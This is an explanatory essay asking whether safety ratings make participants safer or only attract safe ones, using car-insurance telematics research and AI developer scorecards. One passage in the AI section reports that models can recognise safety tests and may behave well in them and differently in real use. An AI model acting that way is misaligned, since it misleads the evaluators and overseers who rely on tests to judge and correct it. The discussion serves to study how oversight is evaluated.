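# Do safety ratings make AI developers safer or only attract safe ones? Selection and incentive effects, from car insurance to AI

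## Two reasons a monitored group can look safer

A safety rating is a judgement, usually by an outsider, of how likely a person, product or company is to cause harm. Health inspectors grade restaurants, insurers score drivers, and public agencies compare hospitals by how many patients die. In the last few years, a few research groups and nonprofits have also begun to grade the companies that build artificial intelligence. The members of a rating scheme can have an excellent safety record for two reasons. Being rated may make them safer, as the people who run such schemes generally hope, or the members that signed up may have been safe already. Economists have tried for decades to tell these two explanations apart, and car insurance gives them unusually good data.

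In telematics insurance, also called usage-based insurance, the price of a policy depends partly on how the customer drives. A device in the car or an app on a phone records hard braking, sudden lane changes, mileage and time of day. Before these devices, insurers estimated risk from age, marital status, credit scores and past accidents. Drivers who accept monitoring have fewer accidents than drivers who refuse it. In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, Ben-Shahar argues for much wider use of the devices and attributes a reduction of roughly 30 percent in fatal accidents to better driving.

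A skeptic has an obvious reply. Who agrees to let an insurer watch them brake? Mostly, one would think, people who brake gently.

Both explanations can be true at once. The selection effect is the part of the gap between participants and everyone else that would exist even if the scheme changed nobody's behavior. The incentive effect is the change in a participant's real safety caused by the monitoring, the rating or the reward. The problem behind the incentive effect is moral hazard, economists' term for people taking less care when somebody else pays for the damage and cannot see how careful they were. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) found both effects in one large American insurer's records, with the incentive effect accounting for 64 percent of the gap.

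### Splitting the gap

For any driver, let Y0 be the number of accidents they would have in a year without monitoring, and Y1 the number they would have with it. E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among", so E[Y0 | joined] is the average number of accidents that the drivers who joined would have had in a year without monitoring.

An insurer can observe the joiners' accident rate with the device in the car, E[Y1 | joined], and the other drivers' rate without it, E[Y0 | did not join]. The observed gap is the joiners' rate minus the others' rate. Add and subtract E[Y0 | joined], which changes nothing, and the gap comes apart into two pieces:

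observed gap = E[Y1 − Y0 | joined] + (E[Y0 | joined] − E[Y0 | did not join])

The term before the plus sign is the incentive effect averaged over the people who joined, called the effect on participants for short. The part in round brackets is the selection effect, which is how much the two groups would have differed with no device in any car. Because Y counts accidents, a negative number means fewer accidents.

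This is an identity, so it holds whatever the drivers are like. The difficulty is that E[Y0 | joined] appears in both pieces and nobody can observe it, since the joiners did have the device. Researchers have to find a stand-in, for instance the same drivers' record after the device comes out of the car, set against the change over the same months among drivers who never had one. (Comparing two changes in this way is called difference-in-differences.)

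In a hypothetical group of 1,000 drivers, 400 would make 4 insurance claims per 100 drivers a year without monitoring, and the other 600 would make 6. The 400 safer drivers join a monitoring program, and their rate falls to 3. The insurer now sees a gap of 3 claims per 100 drivers between members and non-members. Of that gap, 1 claim is due to incentive, because members' rate fell from 4 to 3, and 2 are due to selection, because members would have made 4 claims rather than 6 even without monitoring. Anyone who credits the whole gap to monitoring will conclude that it prevented 12 claims a year among the 400 members, when it prevented 4. Across all 1,000 drivers, yearly claims fall from 52 to 48, which lowers the average only from 5.2 per 100 drivers to 4.8.

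The mistake matters more if a legislature makes the device compulsory because of the gap. If the device caused the whole gap, everyone would end up at 3 claims per 100, or 30 claims in all. If the 600 reluctant drivers improve by as much as the volunteers did, the total will be 42. If they don't change how they drive, it will stay at 48. Jin and Vasserman suspect that the reluctant drivers would improve less, because people who decline monitoring may be less able to change how they drive. The effect on participants is therefore probably larger than the effect on the whole population would be.

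### What each part does to total harm

Suppose instead that the 400 join and drive exactly as before. Their rate stays at 4 and the gap is still 2, but the total is still 52 claims because selection alone prevents no accidents.

Selection does have some value, because an insurer that knows which drivers are careful can charge them less, and they stop paying for other people's crashes. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the Jin and Vasserman paper by NBER, the American research organization that issued it, puts the total gain to drivers and insurers together at about $13 per driver per year. About two-thirds of that came from safer driving, and the rest came from prices that better matched each driver's risk.

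Safety ratings can also reduce harm when the rated party has customers who can switch to a safer competitor. Suppose two companies serve 100 customers each, and one causes 4 injuries a year among its customers while the other causes 6. A rating agency publishes these figures, and 25 customers move from the worse company to the better one. If both companies' injury rates stay the same, the total falls from 10 injuries a year to 9.5. This shift of customers is a third effect, separate from the selection and incentive effects, and it lowers total harm without making either company safer.

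Ratings shift customers to better sellers only if buyers look at the ratings and act on them. Berwick, James and Coye (2003), in *Connections between quality measurement and improvement*, described two pathways from measuring health care to improving it. People can use the data to choose among providers, or providers can change how they deliver care. (They call the first pathway "selection", by which they mean the shift of customers, not the selection effect.) They concluded that neither pathway worked reliably at the time, because those who could have used the data to choose lacked the skill, knowledge and motivation, and health care organizations lacked the capacity to improve. Better sellers also need room for new customers, since a good hospital with every bed full cannot take the patients who choose it for its rating.

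In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics of ratings, Dranove and Jin (2010) add that published information may drive the worst sellers out of business. That is a composition change, in which a group's average moves because members enter or leave, not because any member changes. A composition change can make a program look better or worse than it is. Suppose the 400 monitored drivers, at 3 claims per 100, are joined the following year by 200 of the riskier drivers, who improve from 6 to 5. The members' average rises from 3 to about 3.7, so the program seems to be failing, although every member is driving more safely than they would outside it.

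A monitored group can also look safer because of a score-only improvement, which is a rise in the measured score with no matching rise in safety outside the measurement. In Jin and Vasserman's data, some drivers earned the best possible score by leaving the device plugged into a car that they did not drive. Speed cameras have a milder form of the same weakness. Ben-Shahar notes that drivers slow down near the camera and return to their preferred speed after passing it, so readings taken there overstate the safety of the road as a whole. Dranove and Jin discuss two subtler hazards among companies. A seller can shift effort from a quality that the rating leaves out to one that it covers, and a hospital can raise its survival figures by turning away the sickest patients.

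For this reason the Y in the identity has to be actual harm, such as accidents or claims. If Y is the score instead, any improvement in the score that doesn't reduce harm will be counted in the "incentive effect" and look the same as real progress. Telematics researchers can avoid this problem because insurers record both the scores, which come from the device, and the claims, which come from crashes.

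### Who signs up, and what silence means

Economists call it advantageous selection when safer parties are more likely to join, and adverse selection when riskier parties are. Adverse selection is the older worry in insurance, because the people most eager to buy generous cover may be the ones who expect to need it. A safety scheme can also attract riskier companies, for example if it offers a badge that is easy to earn and that a company with a poor reputation badly wants.

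Advantageous selection makes a scheme look more effective than it is, and adverse selection makes it look less effective. Suppose the 600 riskier drivers in the example join and the careful 400 stay out. If the device cuts the riskier drivers' claims from 6 per 100 to 4, members and non-members end up with the same rate. An insurer that compared only these rates would see no benefit and might cancel a program that was preventing 12 claims a year.

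Advantageous selection, carried far enough, should empty the group that stays out. Suppose five drivers will cost their insurer $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each of them the average, $600. The $200 driver can get a cheaper policy by proving their cost, and does. The remaining four cost $700 on average, so their price goes up, and the $400 driver proves their cost too. The average of the rest is now $800, so the $600 driver, who had nothing to gain at the start, is better off coming forward. The $800 driver follows, and the last driver pays $1,000 whether or not they come forward.

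Economists call this process unraveling. Dranove and Jin trace the formal result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1981 that if sellers know their own quality and can prove it at no cost, buyers will assume that a seller who stays silent has the worst quality, so sellers will disclose. If the world worked this way, voluntary schemes would fill up and disclosure would not need to be compulsory.

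This result often fails in practice. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind it, several of them strong. One is that proof is free. If it isn't, only sellers above a certain quality provide it, and the silent group includes decent sellers as well as bad ones. Buyers must also notice a seller's silence and assume the worst, but patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average. Two rival sellers may both prefer to say nothing, since an open comparison would force them to compete harder on price. Raising the subject can also hurt sales, so a cigarette maker with a somewhat less harmful product gains little by reminding smokers of the harm.

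In car insurance, the obstacle is that people dislike being watched. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid monitoring. A driver who declines may therefore be reckless or just value privacy, and the insurer cannot tell which. It also cannot charge refusers much more, because they can get a cheap policy from a competitor. Safer drivers mind monitoring less, so a refusal is some evidence of risk, but on these estimates it is too weak to start the unraveling. Jin and Vasserman no longer mention unraveling in the abstract of a revised version of the paper, so this explanation probably deserves less weight than the accident figures. They still report there that drivers' reluctance kept participation down and forced the insurer to offer large discounts.

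### Driver, device, discount and accident in AI

In AI ratings, a developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains and releases AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user write malicious software. A scorecard is a published comparison of developers' safety practices, their disclosures or their models' test results. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine developers under 37 headings, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades, the highest of which was a C+. Other groups publish narrower comparisons. The nonprofit SaferAI, for example, ranks developers' written plans for managing severe risks.

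The parts of the insurance story have rough counterparts:

| Car insurance | AI |
|---|---|
| Driver | The developer, and in some respects the model |
| Monitoring device | Evaluations, outside audits, questionnaires, reviews of published documents |
| Discount | Reputation, customers, investment, perhaps gentler treatment by regulators |
| Accident | Harm from a model in actual use, such as a cyberattack that it helped to carry out |

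The comparison is weakest in the top row. The driver who signs up for telematics is also the one whose driving is monitored, but in AI the developer decides whether to take part and the model is tested, so monitoring can affect the behavior of either one. Fattahi's (2026) *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the review of that name, which more than 30 countries back, reports that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. A model with this ability may behave well in the test and differently afterward, a score-only improvement that the developer need not have intended. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a news item about the same review, also says that tests before release do not always predict behavior in the real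 world.

The bottom row raises a different problem. Insurers hold claims data on millions of drivers, but there are only a few leading AI developers, the worst harms are rare or have not happened yet, and nobody keeps a complete register of the lesser ones. The Future of Life Institute judges present harm mostly from test scores and documented incidents, and it acknowledges that this probably understates the harm. It is also unclear how much the shift of customers to safer developers would help. If harm grows with use, the shift reduces it, but if a model can help with a catastrophic attack, one determined user is enough, however small the model's market share.

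A developer cannot stay out of the Index, because the panel grades it on public evidence, but it can decline the accompanying survey of 35 questions. Five of the nine developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the survey in 2026, and they took the top five places. Their published scores average about 1.8, compared with about 0.6 for the other four, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

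Selection and incentive may both contribute to that gap of 1.2 points, as with the gap between monitored and unmonitored drivers. Developers that take safety seriously may be readier to answer questions about it, which would be selection. The prospect of being asked every six months may have led some of them to adopt better policies, which would be incentive. But some of the gap may come from the act of replying rather than from any difference in safety, because answering is itself one of the 37 indicators and the answers gave the panel evidence of good practice that it could not have found elsewhere. Unlike buyers in a market that unravels, the panel did not take silence as proof of the worst. Alibaba Cloud did not answer and finished 0.01 points behind Z.ai, which did. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, it has difficulty telling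 a developer with poor safety practices from one that describes its practices badly.

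## How one car insurer's data separated the two effects

When only some companies answer a questionnaire, the gap in their grades doesn't show how they would have behaved if nobody had asked. Jin and Vasserman could get closer to an answer for drivers, because the insurer they studied monitored volunteers for at most six months and then kept insuring them. Its records therefore cover the same people with and without monitoring.

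### The program and its drivers

The insurer, which Jin and Vasserman do not name, offered monitoring only to new customers, who had to decide just before they saw the prices for different levels of cover. The insurer told them it would track mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, but not exactly how it would turn the readings into a discount. Anyone who accepted got a discount on the first six months, however they drove. This opt-in discount averaged 4.6 percent in the data behind the paper's price estimates.

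The insurer then mailed the driver a small device, and the driver had until the end of the fifth month to record about 100 to 150 days of driving. The device could beep at bad driving, the insurer sent reminders by text message and app, and drivers could look up their trips online. The insurer then calculated a score and adjusted the driver's price. The average adjustment was a discount of about 7 percent, though some drivers paid more. The adjustment stayed in place at later renewals, and the insurer did not monitor the driver again, so careful driving after the device was removed could not improve the score.

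The records cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, for an average of almost two years each. Jin and Vasserman kept only policies with one driver and one car, so that the person who bought the insurance was also the person driving. They counted liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly to blame for an accident involving someone else. Such accidents are harder to hide than a scrape against a gatepost, which monitored drivers might be especially tempted not to report.

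Such claims are rare, so a study like this needs many drivers. The average driver made about 0.05 per half-year, or one every ten years. The researchers counted claims rather than adding up their cost, because a few very large claims would have dominated the total.

### What happened when the device came out

Jin and Vasserman used a removal design, measuring the program's effect by checking whether claims rose when monitoring ended. They could not compare customers before and after joining because the insurer could not track a customer's claims from one half-year to the next before the customer arrived.

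A rise by itself would prove little, because claims may drift for reasons that affect every customer, so they set it against the change among drivers who had no device. Their simplest regression gives these averages, in claims per 1,000 drivers per half-year:

| | First half-year | Next two half-years |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who completed monitoring | 32 | 39 |
| Other drivers | 45 | 44 |

Claims among the monitored drivers rose by 7 after the device was removed, while claims among the others fell by 1, a difference of 8.

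Written as an equation, the same difference-in-differences calculation is:

C = α + τ·M + ω·After + θ·(M × After) + controls + error

C is the number of claims one driver makes in one half-year. M is 1 for a driver who completed monitoring and 0 for anyone else. After is 0 in the first half-year and 1 in later ones, so M × After is 1 only for a monitored driver whose monitoring has ended. Without the controls, the coefficients reproduce the table:

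- α is the claim rate of the other drivers in the first half-year, 45 per 1,000.
- τ is the gap between the groups while the device is in the car, −13. It mixes selection and incentive.
- ω is the change over time among the other drivers, −1.
- θ is the extra change among monitored drivers when monitoring ends, +8. It is the incentive effect with the sign reversed, since claims go up when the incentive goes away.
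- τ + θ is the gap that remains after monitoring, −5. This is the design's estimate of the selection effect.

The controls account for what the insurer already knew about each driver, such as age, car, credit history and past violations, as well as the state, the date and the level of cover. With these controls, θ is 0.009 claims per driver, or 9 per 1,000. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is 0.001.

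### From nine claims to 64 percent

After monitoring, the volunteers made about 39 claims per 1,000, so 9 fewer is a reduction of 23 percent. The better-known figure of 30 percent is Jin and Vasserman's estimate of the effect if monitoring had lasted the whole half-year. Volunteers who finished in the first half-year had the device in the car for an average of 142 days out of about 182, and dividing 23 percent by 142/182 gives 29.5 percent. NBER's summary presents the 30 percent as the drop in claims during the monitoring period, but the drop Jin and Vasserman measured was 23 percent.

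The adjustment assumes that the benefit grows in proportion to the days of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman tested this with another regression, which used differences in how long volunteers had the device. Managers told them that late finishes were mostly due to faulty devices and slow mail, not to the drivers' choices. This regression gave almost the same estimate, 29.6 percent.

To split the gap between volunteers and others, they ran a separate regression on the first half-year alone, with the same controls. Volunteers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than other drivers. In the terms of the identity:

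observed gap (−14) = incentive effect (−9) + selection effect (−5)

The incentive effect of 9 is 64 percent of the gap of 14, but this share is approximate. The 9 comes from drivers who stayed with the insurer for 18 months. Among those drivers the first-half-year gap was 12, which would make the incentive share 75 percent. If the device had stayed in the car for the full half-year, the incentive effect would be about 11.5 and the gap 16.5, for a share of 70 percent. Sampling error could plausibly move the share by another ten percentage points in either direction.

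Jin and Vasserman's model of how drivers choose insurers, cover and monitoring suggests that the incentive effect accounts for a smaller share of the gap. It implies that even without a device, volunteers would have been 21 percent less risky than other drivers, well above the 11 percent from five claims out of 45. If the model is right about selection, and monitoring cuts claims by 23 to 30 percent, the incentive effect accounts for about half of the gap. The model uses data from three midwestern states rather than all 22, which may explain some of the disagreement. A range of half to three-quarters is a safer summary of the evidence than 64 percent.

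The monitoring scores are separate evidence that drivers differ in lasting ways. Volunteers who scored one standard deviation worse than average made 29 percent more claims in the six months after monitoring ended. Drivers with the best scores later made 60 percent fewer claims than people who had not been monitored, and those with the worst scores made 40 percent more. The volunteers were safer on average, but they included some quite dangerous drivers. Taking recent claims into account barely changed how well the scores predicted later ones. That makes sense because a typical driver has one claim in ten years, so an insurer can learn almost nothing about a driver from six months without a claim, and more from a device that records their braking every day.

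### How well the design holds up

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without monitoring, the volunteers' claims would have changed over time by as much as everyone else's. Jin and Vasserman could not check this on the period before customers joined, so they ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for later half-years, when nobody had a device. If the volunteers' claims were rising for some unrelated reason, they should have kept rising in those periods.

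The extra change among former volunteers was −1 per 1,000 from the second half-year to the third, 0 from the third to the fourth, and −1 from the fourth to the fifth, no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence against a slow drift, but it doesn't rule out something peculiar to a customer's first six months. For example, people may volunteer when they have already resolved to drive better, then lapse whether or not they have a device.

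Dropouts are another possible source of error. About 27 percent of the drivers who began monitoring did not finish, and the main analysis groups them with the unmonitored drivers. If drivers tended to quit after a crash, their claims would count in the comparison group, making monitoring look better than it was. This seems to have been very rare. Of more than 10,000 claims among monitored drivers, only 13 fell within a week of the driver dropping out. Nearly all who quit did so during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty. When Jin and Vasserman repeated the analysis on everyone who had started, adjusting for time monitored, they found a larger effect. They concede that some drivers may have quit because they found they could not improve, in which case the estimate describes only people who could.

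The researchers used a balanced panel, keeping only drivers who stayed for all three half-years, and so dropped 46 percent of their data. Because the same people appear throughout, changes in the mix of drivers could not distort the comparison. But customers don't leave at random. A claim could raise a driver's price by 10 to 50 percent at renewal and lead them to switch to a competitor, so the drivers who stayed probably had fewer early claims than those who left. This distortion cancels out if it is equally strong among volunteers and unmonitored drivers. It may not be, because volunteers who earned no discount were more sensitive to price than unmonitored drivers, and volunteers who earned one were less sensitive. When the researchers followed a smaller panel for six half-years, they again found a reduction of 9 claims per 1,000, so the result does not depend on the choice of 18 months.

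The main numbers have barely changed between versions of the study. Jin and Vasserman's slides from a Federal Trade Commission conference in November 2019 already included the 30 percent reduction and the 29 percent increase in claims for a worse score. Another version, with a slightly different title and a reworded abstract, also gives 30 percent. In September 2022, Jin's CV listed the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*. Vasserman's faculty profile at Stanford Graduate School of Business still lists it as a working paper from July 2021, so there is no journal version with corrected figures.

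### Learning that looks like selection

The removal design has a weakness that more data from the same program would not fix. It uses the volunteers' claims after monitoring to estimate how they would have driven if they had never had a device. But if a few months of beeping taught some of them to brake earlier, and they kept the habit, their later claims would be lower because of the program. The calculation would count that improvement as a difference that existed before they joined.

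Two quite different histories fit the estimates equally well. The figures are claims per 1,000 drivers per half-year, rounded and without any drift over time:

| | No learning | Lasting learning |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers | 45 | 45 |
| Volunteers with the device | 31 | 31 |
| Volunteers after the device | 40 | 40 |
| Volunteers if they had never had it | 40 | 45 |
| True incentive effect while monitored | 9 | 14 |
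| True selection effect | 5 | 0 |

The histories differ only in how the volunteers would have driven if they had never had the device, which nobody can observe. In the "lasting learning" column, the volunteers were ordinary drivers and the program caused the whole gap, but the removal design would still give 9 for incentive and 5 for selection.

An insurer has little reason to care whether a driver was already careful or learned caution from being monitored, because a driver who now makes claims at the lower rate deserves the lower price either way. A regulator thinking of extending monitoring to more drivers should care a lot, because if the learning lasts, six months of tracking would keep preventing accidents for years.

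Jin and Vasserman acknowledge that ignoring learning may exaggerate the selection effect. To test for learning, they used speeding violations from before the drivers joined, which the device cannot have influenced, and could not reject the hypothesis that no learning had taken place. This result doesn't rule out learning, because the evidence may have been too thin to detect it and speeding violations are a rough guide to how someone drives. The placebo results are slightly more informative. If drivers had learned something and then slowly forgotten it, the former volunteers' claims should have gradually moved back toward everyone else's, but the gap was still 4 or 5 claims per 1,000 up to two years after monitoring. Any learning must therefore have lasted or been too small to notice.

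Drivers could plausibly have formed lasting habits. Jin (2023) reports in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* that a single text-message warning led to a persistent drop in drivers' handheld phone use. Such habits would be part of the incentive effect, so if drivers formed them, the estimate of 9 claims is too low. In principle, the estimate could instead be too high, if drivers who had behaved for five months then drove worse than they ever had before. But a brief relapse is unlikely to explain much, because it should have worn off, and the gap stayed steady in later half-years.

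### Watched, paid or reminded

While the device was in the car, drivers knew they were being watched, could earn money by driving well, and got beeps and messages when they slipped. All of these ended together, so the removal design measures their combined effect. People sometimes behave better just because they know someone is observing them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Jin and Vasserman say they cannot separate this from the response to money. They count it as part of the incentive effect, reasoning that a driver has to know about the tracking to respond to the reward.

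An insurer sells monitoring, feedback and payment as one package, so it has little need to know how much each contributes, but anyone who wants to copy only one part does. A rating scheme that monitors without paying, or that pays but gives no feedback until the end, might get much less than a 23 percent reduction, and this study can't be used to estimate how much less.

The effect may also depend on the kind of reward. The insurer used the score to predict how risky drivers would be later, when no device was in the car, and set future prices accordingly. Drivers had to change their behavior months before they received a discount, and many evidently did. Jin and Vasserman caution that paying drivers directly for careful driving instead could have an effect of a different size.

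The claims figures also don't show what the drivers changed. High mileage counted against them, so some of the reduction may have come from people driving less, which prevents accidents but isn't the same as driving better.

The 9 claims are an effect on participants. Jin and Vasserman compared volunteers by age, record, cover and other characteristics and found no systematic pattern in who responded more or less. Because this comparison included only volunteers, it doesn't show how the drivers who refused would have responded, and the researchers declined to project their results onto a program with much higher participation.

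### What monitoring was worth, and why so few accepted

Only about 15 percent of eligible new customers completed monitoring in the three states used in the model, and monitored drivers made up 3 percent of the whole market. Jin and Vasserman estimated the $93 that the average driver would give up to avoid monitoring by calculating what drivers stood to gain financially from accepting, then solving for the amount of dislike that would explain why so many refused. The estimates for half of all drivers fall between $80 and $105. The figure covers whatever put people off, including loss of privacy, the bother of fitting a device, the effort of driving gently and mistaken beliefs about the likely discount. The same drivers also passed up an average of $284 a year by not switching insurers, which is further reason not to treat the $93 as the price of privacy alone.

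The dislike also affected who joined. It was stronger among riskier drivers, even after the model allowed for the smaller discounts they could expect, so money alone does not seem to explain why the safer drivers joined. A simpler version of the model, which left out this link and some variation in how much drivers liked the insurer, produced a selection effect of only 6.7 percent, compared with 21 percent in the full version.

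The total gain of about $13 per driver per year is an average over everyone in the market, most of whom never had a device. Drivers gained $11.60 each, the insurer gained $7.90, and its competitors lost $6.20 as some of their safer customers left, which adds up to $13.30. When Jin and Vasserman reran the model assuming that monitoring did not make anyone drive more safely, the gain shrank to $4.80, so safer driving accounts for $8.50 of the $13.30, or 64 percent. This matches the incentive effect's share of the claims gap only by coincidence, since that is a share of claims rather than dollars. More accurate prices were worth less partly because the law already requires liability insurance, so better prices could only persuade people to buy more of it. Total cover rose by just 0.28 percent.

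In the model, the insurer's most profitable plan was to raise the opt-in discount from 4.6 to 22.1 percent and charge drivers who didn't opt in 2.7 percent more. This would have raised monitored drivers' share of the market from 3 to 4.4 percent. The insurer could afford such a large discount only because it kept the scores to itself and could earn the money back at renewal. When Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule forcing it to share the scores, competitors lured away the drivers whose scores showed they were safe. The insurer then cut its opt-in discount to 8.3 percent, and monitored drivers made up 3.4 percent of the market.

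## What other telematics studies and trials found

Jin and Vasserman could count claims, but they could not see what monitored drivers did differently behind the wheel. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, had the opposite kind of data. A major American insurer gave them daily readings from the devices, but they had no crash records to set beside them. (They published the study in the journal *Marketing Science* in 2019.)

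### Hard braking, week by week

The study covers 135,540 new customers in 15 states between March 2012 and November 2014. About 30 percent of them accepted a device for up to 26 weeks. The device beeped whenever they braked hard, and good drivers could earn a permanent discount of up to 25 percent. The volunteers were nine years younger on average than the customers who declined, and slightly riskier according to the insurer's ordinary formula. A young driver with a high premium has the most to gain from a discount, so volunteers are not always the drivers an insurer would rate as safest.

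The monitored drivers braked hard an average of 5.5 times a day in the first week and fewer than 3 times a day in the last. Much of that fall came from a change in which drivers were still being monitored. About 35 percent left early, many of them in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer told them what discount they had earned so far. The average fell steeply in those weeks, probably in part because some of the drivers who braked hard most often were leaving.

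To remove this distortion, Soleymanian and colleagues compared each driver only with that driver's own first week. By this measure, drivers ended up braking hard 0.61 fewer times a day, a much smaller change than the raw averages suggest. They describe this as a 21 percent reduction, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A fall of 0.61 is 11 percent of 5.5, and about 15 percent of the roughly 4 daily hard brakes they report for each age group in the first week.

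Most of the improvement came in the first six weeks, and drivers did not relapse while the device was in the car. Their mileage did not change, which makes it less likely that claims fell in Jin and Vasserman's data because people drove less, though these figures would miss a driver who cut back on the first day. Similarly, the study understates the effect on braking if people start driving gently as soon as they plug the device in, because the first week is then already better than normal. It overstates the effect if they need a week to get used to the beeping. There is also no comparison group, because nobody recorded the braking of drivers without a device.

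Drivers seem to have responded to money as well as feedback. Four of the 15 states have "no-fault" insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays for their injuries whoever caused the crash. Premiums are higher there, so the same percentage discount is worth more. Drivers in those states improved their scores by 5.7 points, compared with 4.6 elsewhere. This is only suggestive, because the four states could differ from the other eleven in many other ways.

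### Road deaths across whole states

Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*, tried to measure the effect of monitoring on deaths by counting accidents among all drivers, monitored or not. The insurer Progressive launched its monitoring program in six states in 2008 and expanded it to 43 by 2012. Four other large insurers followed, at different times in different states. If monitoring prevents deaths, fatal accidents should fall in a state after each program starts there, relative to states where it has not started yet.

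A study using data from 1994 to 2014 found that each additional insurer with a telematics program reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by 1.6 percent. The average state had 2.88 programs by 2014, which implies a total reduction of 4.6 percent. Surveys suggested that about 9 percent of drivers had enrolled. Dividing 4.6 by 9 gives the study's estimate that enrolled drivers cut their risk of a fatal accident by about half.

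A state might have made its roads safer in the same year that monitoring arrived. To check for this, Reimers and Shiller also looked at accidents outside the state where the car was registered. Better highway lighting in Alabama cannot prevent crashes in Texas, so a fall in Texas crashes involving cars registered in Alabama must have another cause. Reimers and Shiller found that out-of-state accidents fell too in the first few years after programs arrived. The test rules out only changes to the roads, because a stricter licensing exam in Alabama would also make its drivers safer in Texas.

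Jin and Vasserman dispute Reimers and Shiller's dates. For the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, those dates put the program's start up to four years earlier than the company's own data indicate. Jin and Vasserman attribute most of the discrepancy to trials and development work before the full program. Reimers and Shiller got some of their dates directly from insurers, so the two pairs may define the start differently. But if hardly any customers had a device in those early years, monitoring can't have caused the drop in deaths.

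The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Jin and Vasserman cite an industry estimate that monitoring had under 4 percent of the market in 2014. For monitored drivers to account for a 4.6 percent reduction across a state, their own fatal accidents would have to fall by more than 100 percent (4.6 divided by 4). That isn't strictly impossible, because preventing a collision also spares the other car, but monitored drivers would have to almost stop having fatal accidents. If they instead had 30 percent fewer, matching the reduction in claims in Jin and Vasserman's study, a state's total would fall by only about 1.2 percent.

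The timing makes this worse. Reimers and Shiller found the largest effect in the first few years of a program, when the fewest drivers had joined, and little after three years. They took the decline as a sign that drivers made an effort while monitored and then stopped, since some programs monitored people for as little as 30 days. But if only drivers with a device currently in the car were safer, the group responsible for the whole reduction was even smaller than the enrollment figures suggest. Something else probably caused much of the reduction. The journal version, *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance* (2019), still reports a "meaningful impact" on fatal accidents.

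Neither study supports the roughly 30 percent reduction in fatal accidents that Ben-Shahar (2023) cites. The number matches Jin and Vasserman's, but theirs is a reduction in liability claims, very few of which involve a death.

### Trials that assigned rewards at random

A randomized trial assigns the reward at random, so careful drivers cannot select themselves into the rewarded group. They can still choose to join the trial, though, so the result applies to the kind of people who sign up.

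Bolderdijk and Steg (2011), in *Pay-as-you-Drive Vehicle Insurance as a Tool to Reduce Crash Risk*, describe an experiment they ran with two colleagues in the Netherlands. They wrote to about 6,000 customers under 30 from five insurers, invited 228 to take part, and got usable speeding data on 141. Every participant's car had a GPS unit for eight months. During the middle four months, drivers in the incentive group could earn up to €50 a month: €30 for keeping to the speed limit, €15 for driving less and €5 for staying off the road on weekend nights. A website showed them how much they were on course to earn. Drivers in the control group got €200 at the end regardless of how they drove.

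The researchers measured the share of distance that each person drove at least 6 percent over the speed limit. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a modest but significant reduction in speeding, which disappeared when the payments stopped. Bolderdijk and Steg concluded that this kind of insurance does not change drivers' habits.

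The Dutch trial helps show whether drivers learn lasting habits from such a program, which Jin and Vasserman could not settle. It had a control group, two months of data from before the rewards and two months from after. No lasting habits showed up in the final two months. But the GPS units recorded both groups throughout, so the trial tested the effect of adding payment and feedback to monitoring. It can't show whether monitoring alone has a lasting effect.

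*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) tested payment and feedback separately on US customers of Progressive who were already using its monitoring app. Of 17,663 people invited, 2,109 agreed, so the participants had volunteered twice, first for monitoring and then for the trial. The app measured how long they handled their phones while driving, but phone use did not affect their insurance price at the time. The median at the start was 216 seconds per hour.

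For seven weeks in 2019, one group got a weekly message comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers. Another could earn up to $50 at the end but got no messages. Three more groups got both, with different amounts and schedules of payment, and a control group got neither. The groups with both used their phones 15 to 21 percent less than the control group. Neither messages nor money alone clearly reduced phone use.

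Combining weekly messages with a distant reward may work because drivers forget about the reward without reminders and have little reason to act on the messages alone. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason to doubt that a published score will change behavior without a reward attached.

Neither trial measured crashes, and neither was nearly large enough to detect a change in them. If monitoring cut claims from 40 to 31 per 1,000 drivers per half-year, as in Jin and Vasserman's data, a six-month trial would by a standard calculation need at least 7,000 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Researchers therefore measure speeding or phone use and assume that if these fall, crashes will too. That assumption is reasonable for speeding, but it leaves the size of the benefit unknown. The protocol for the *FEEDBACK trial* describes an experiment aimed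 at crashes themselves, in which drivers start with AU$120 and lose AU$24 for each month that they miss a safe-driving target.

### The drivers who check the app

Companies that sell telematics often use a weaker kind of evidence. *Motivating Safer Driving with Telematics*, by Pinals, Kerin and colleagues at the telematics company Cambridge Mobile Telematics, compares the first and third months in a program for each of 100,000 American drivers. It focuses on the riskiest fifth, who scored below 70 out of 100 in the first month. Within this group, it compares "highly engaged" drivers, who opened the app at least 20 times in the third month, with drivers who never opened it that month.

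Among risky drivers, 63 percent of the highly engaged improved their score, compared with 45 percent of those who never opened the app. The highly engaged group also cut phone distraction by 20 percent, hard braking by 9 percent and speeding by 27 percent. The study predicts that if other drivers improved their braking and phone use as much, injury claims would fall by 5.5 percent.

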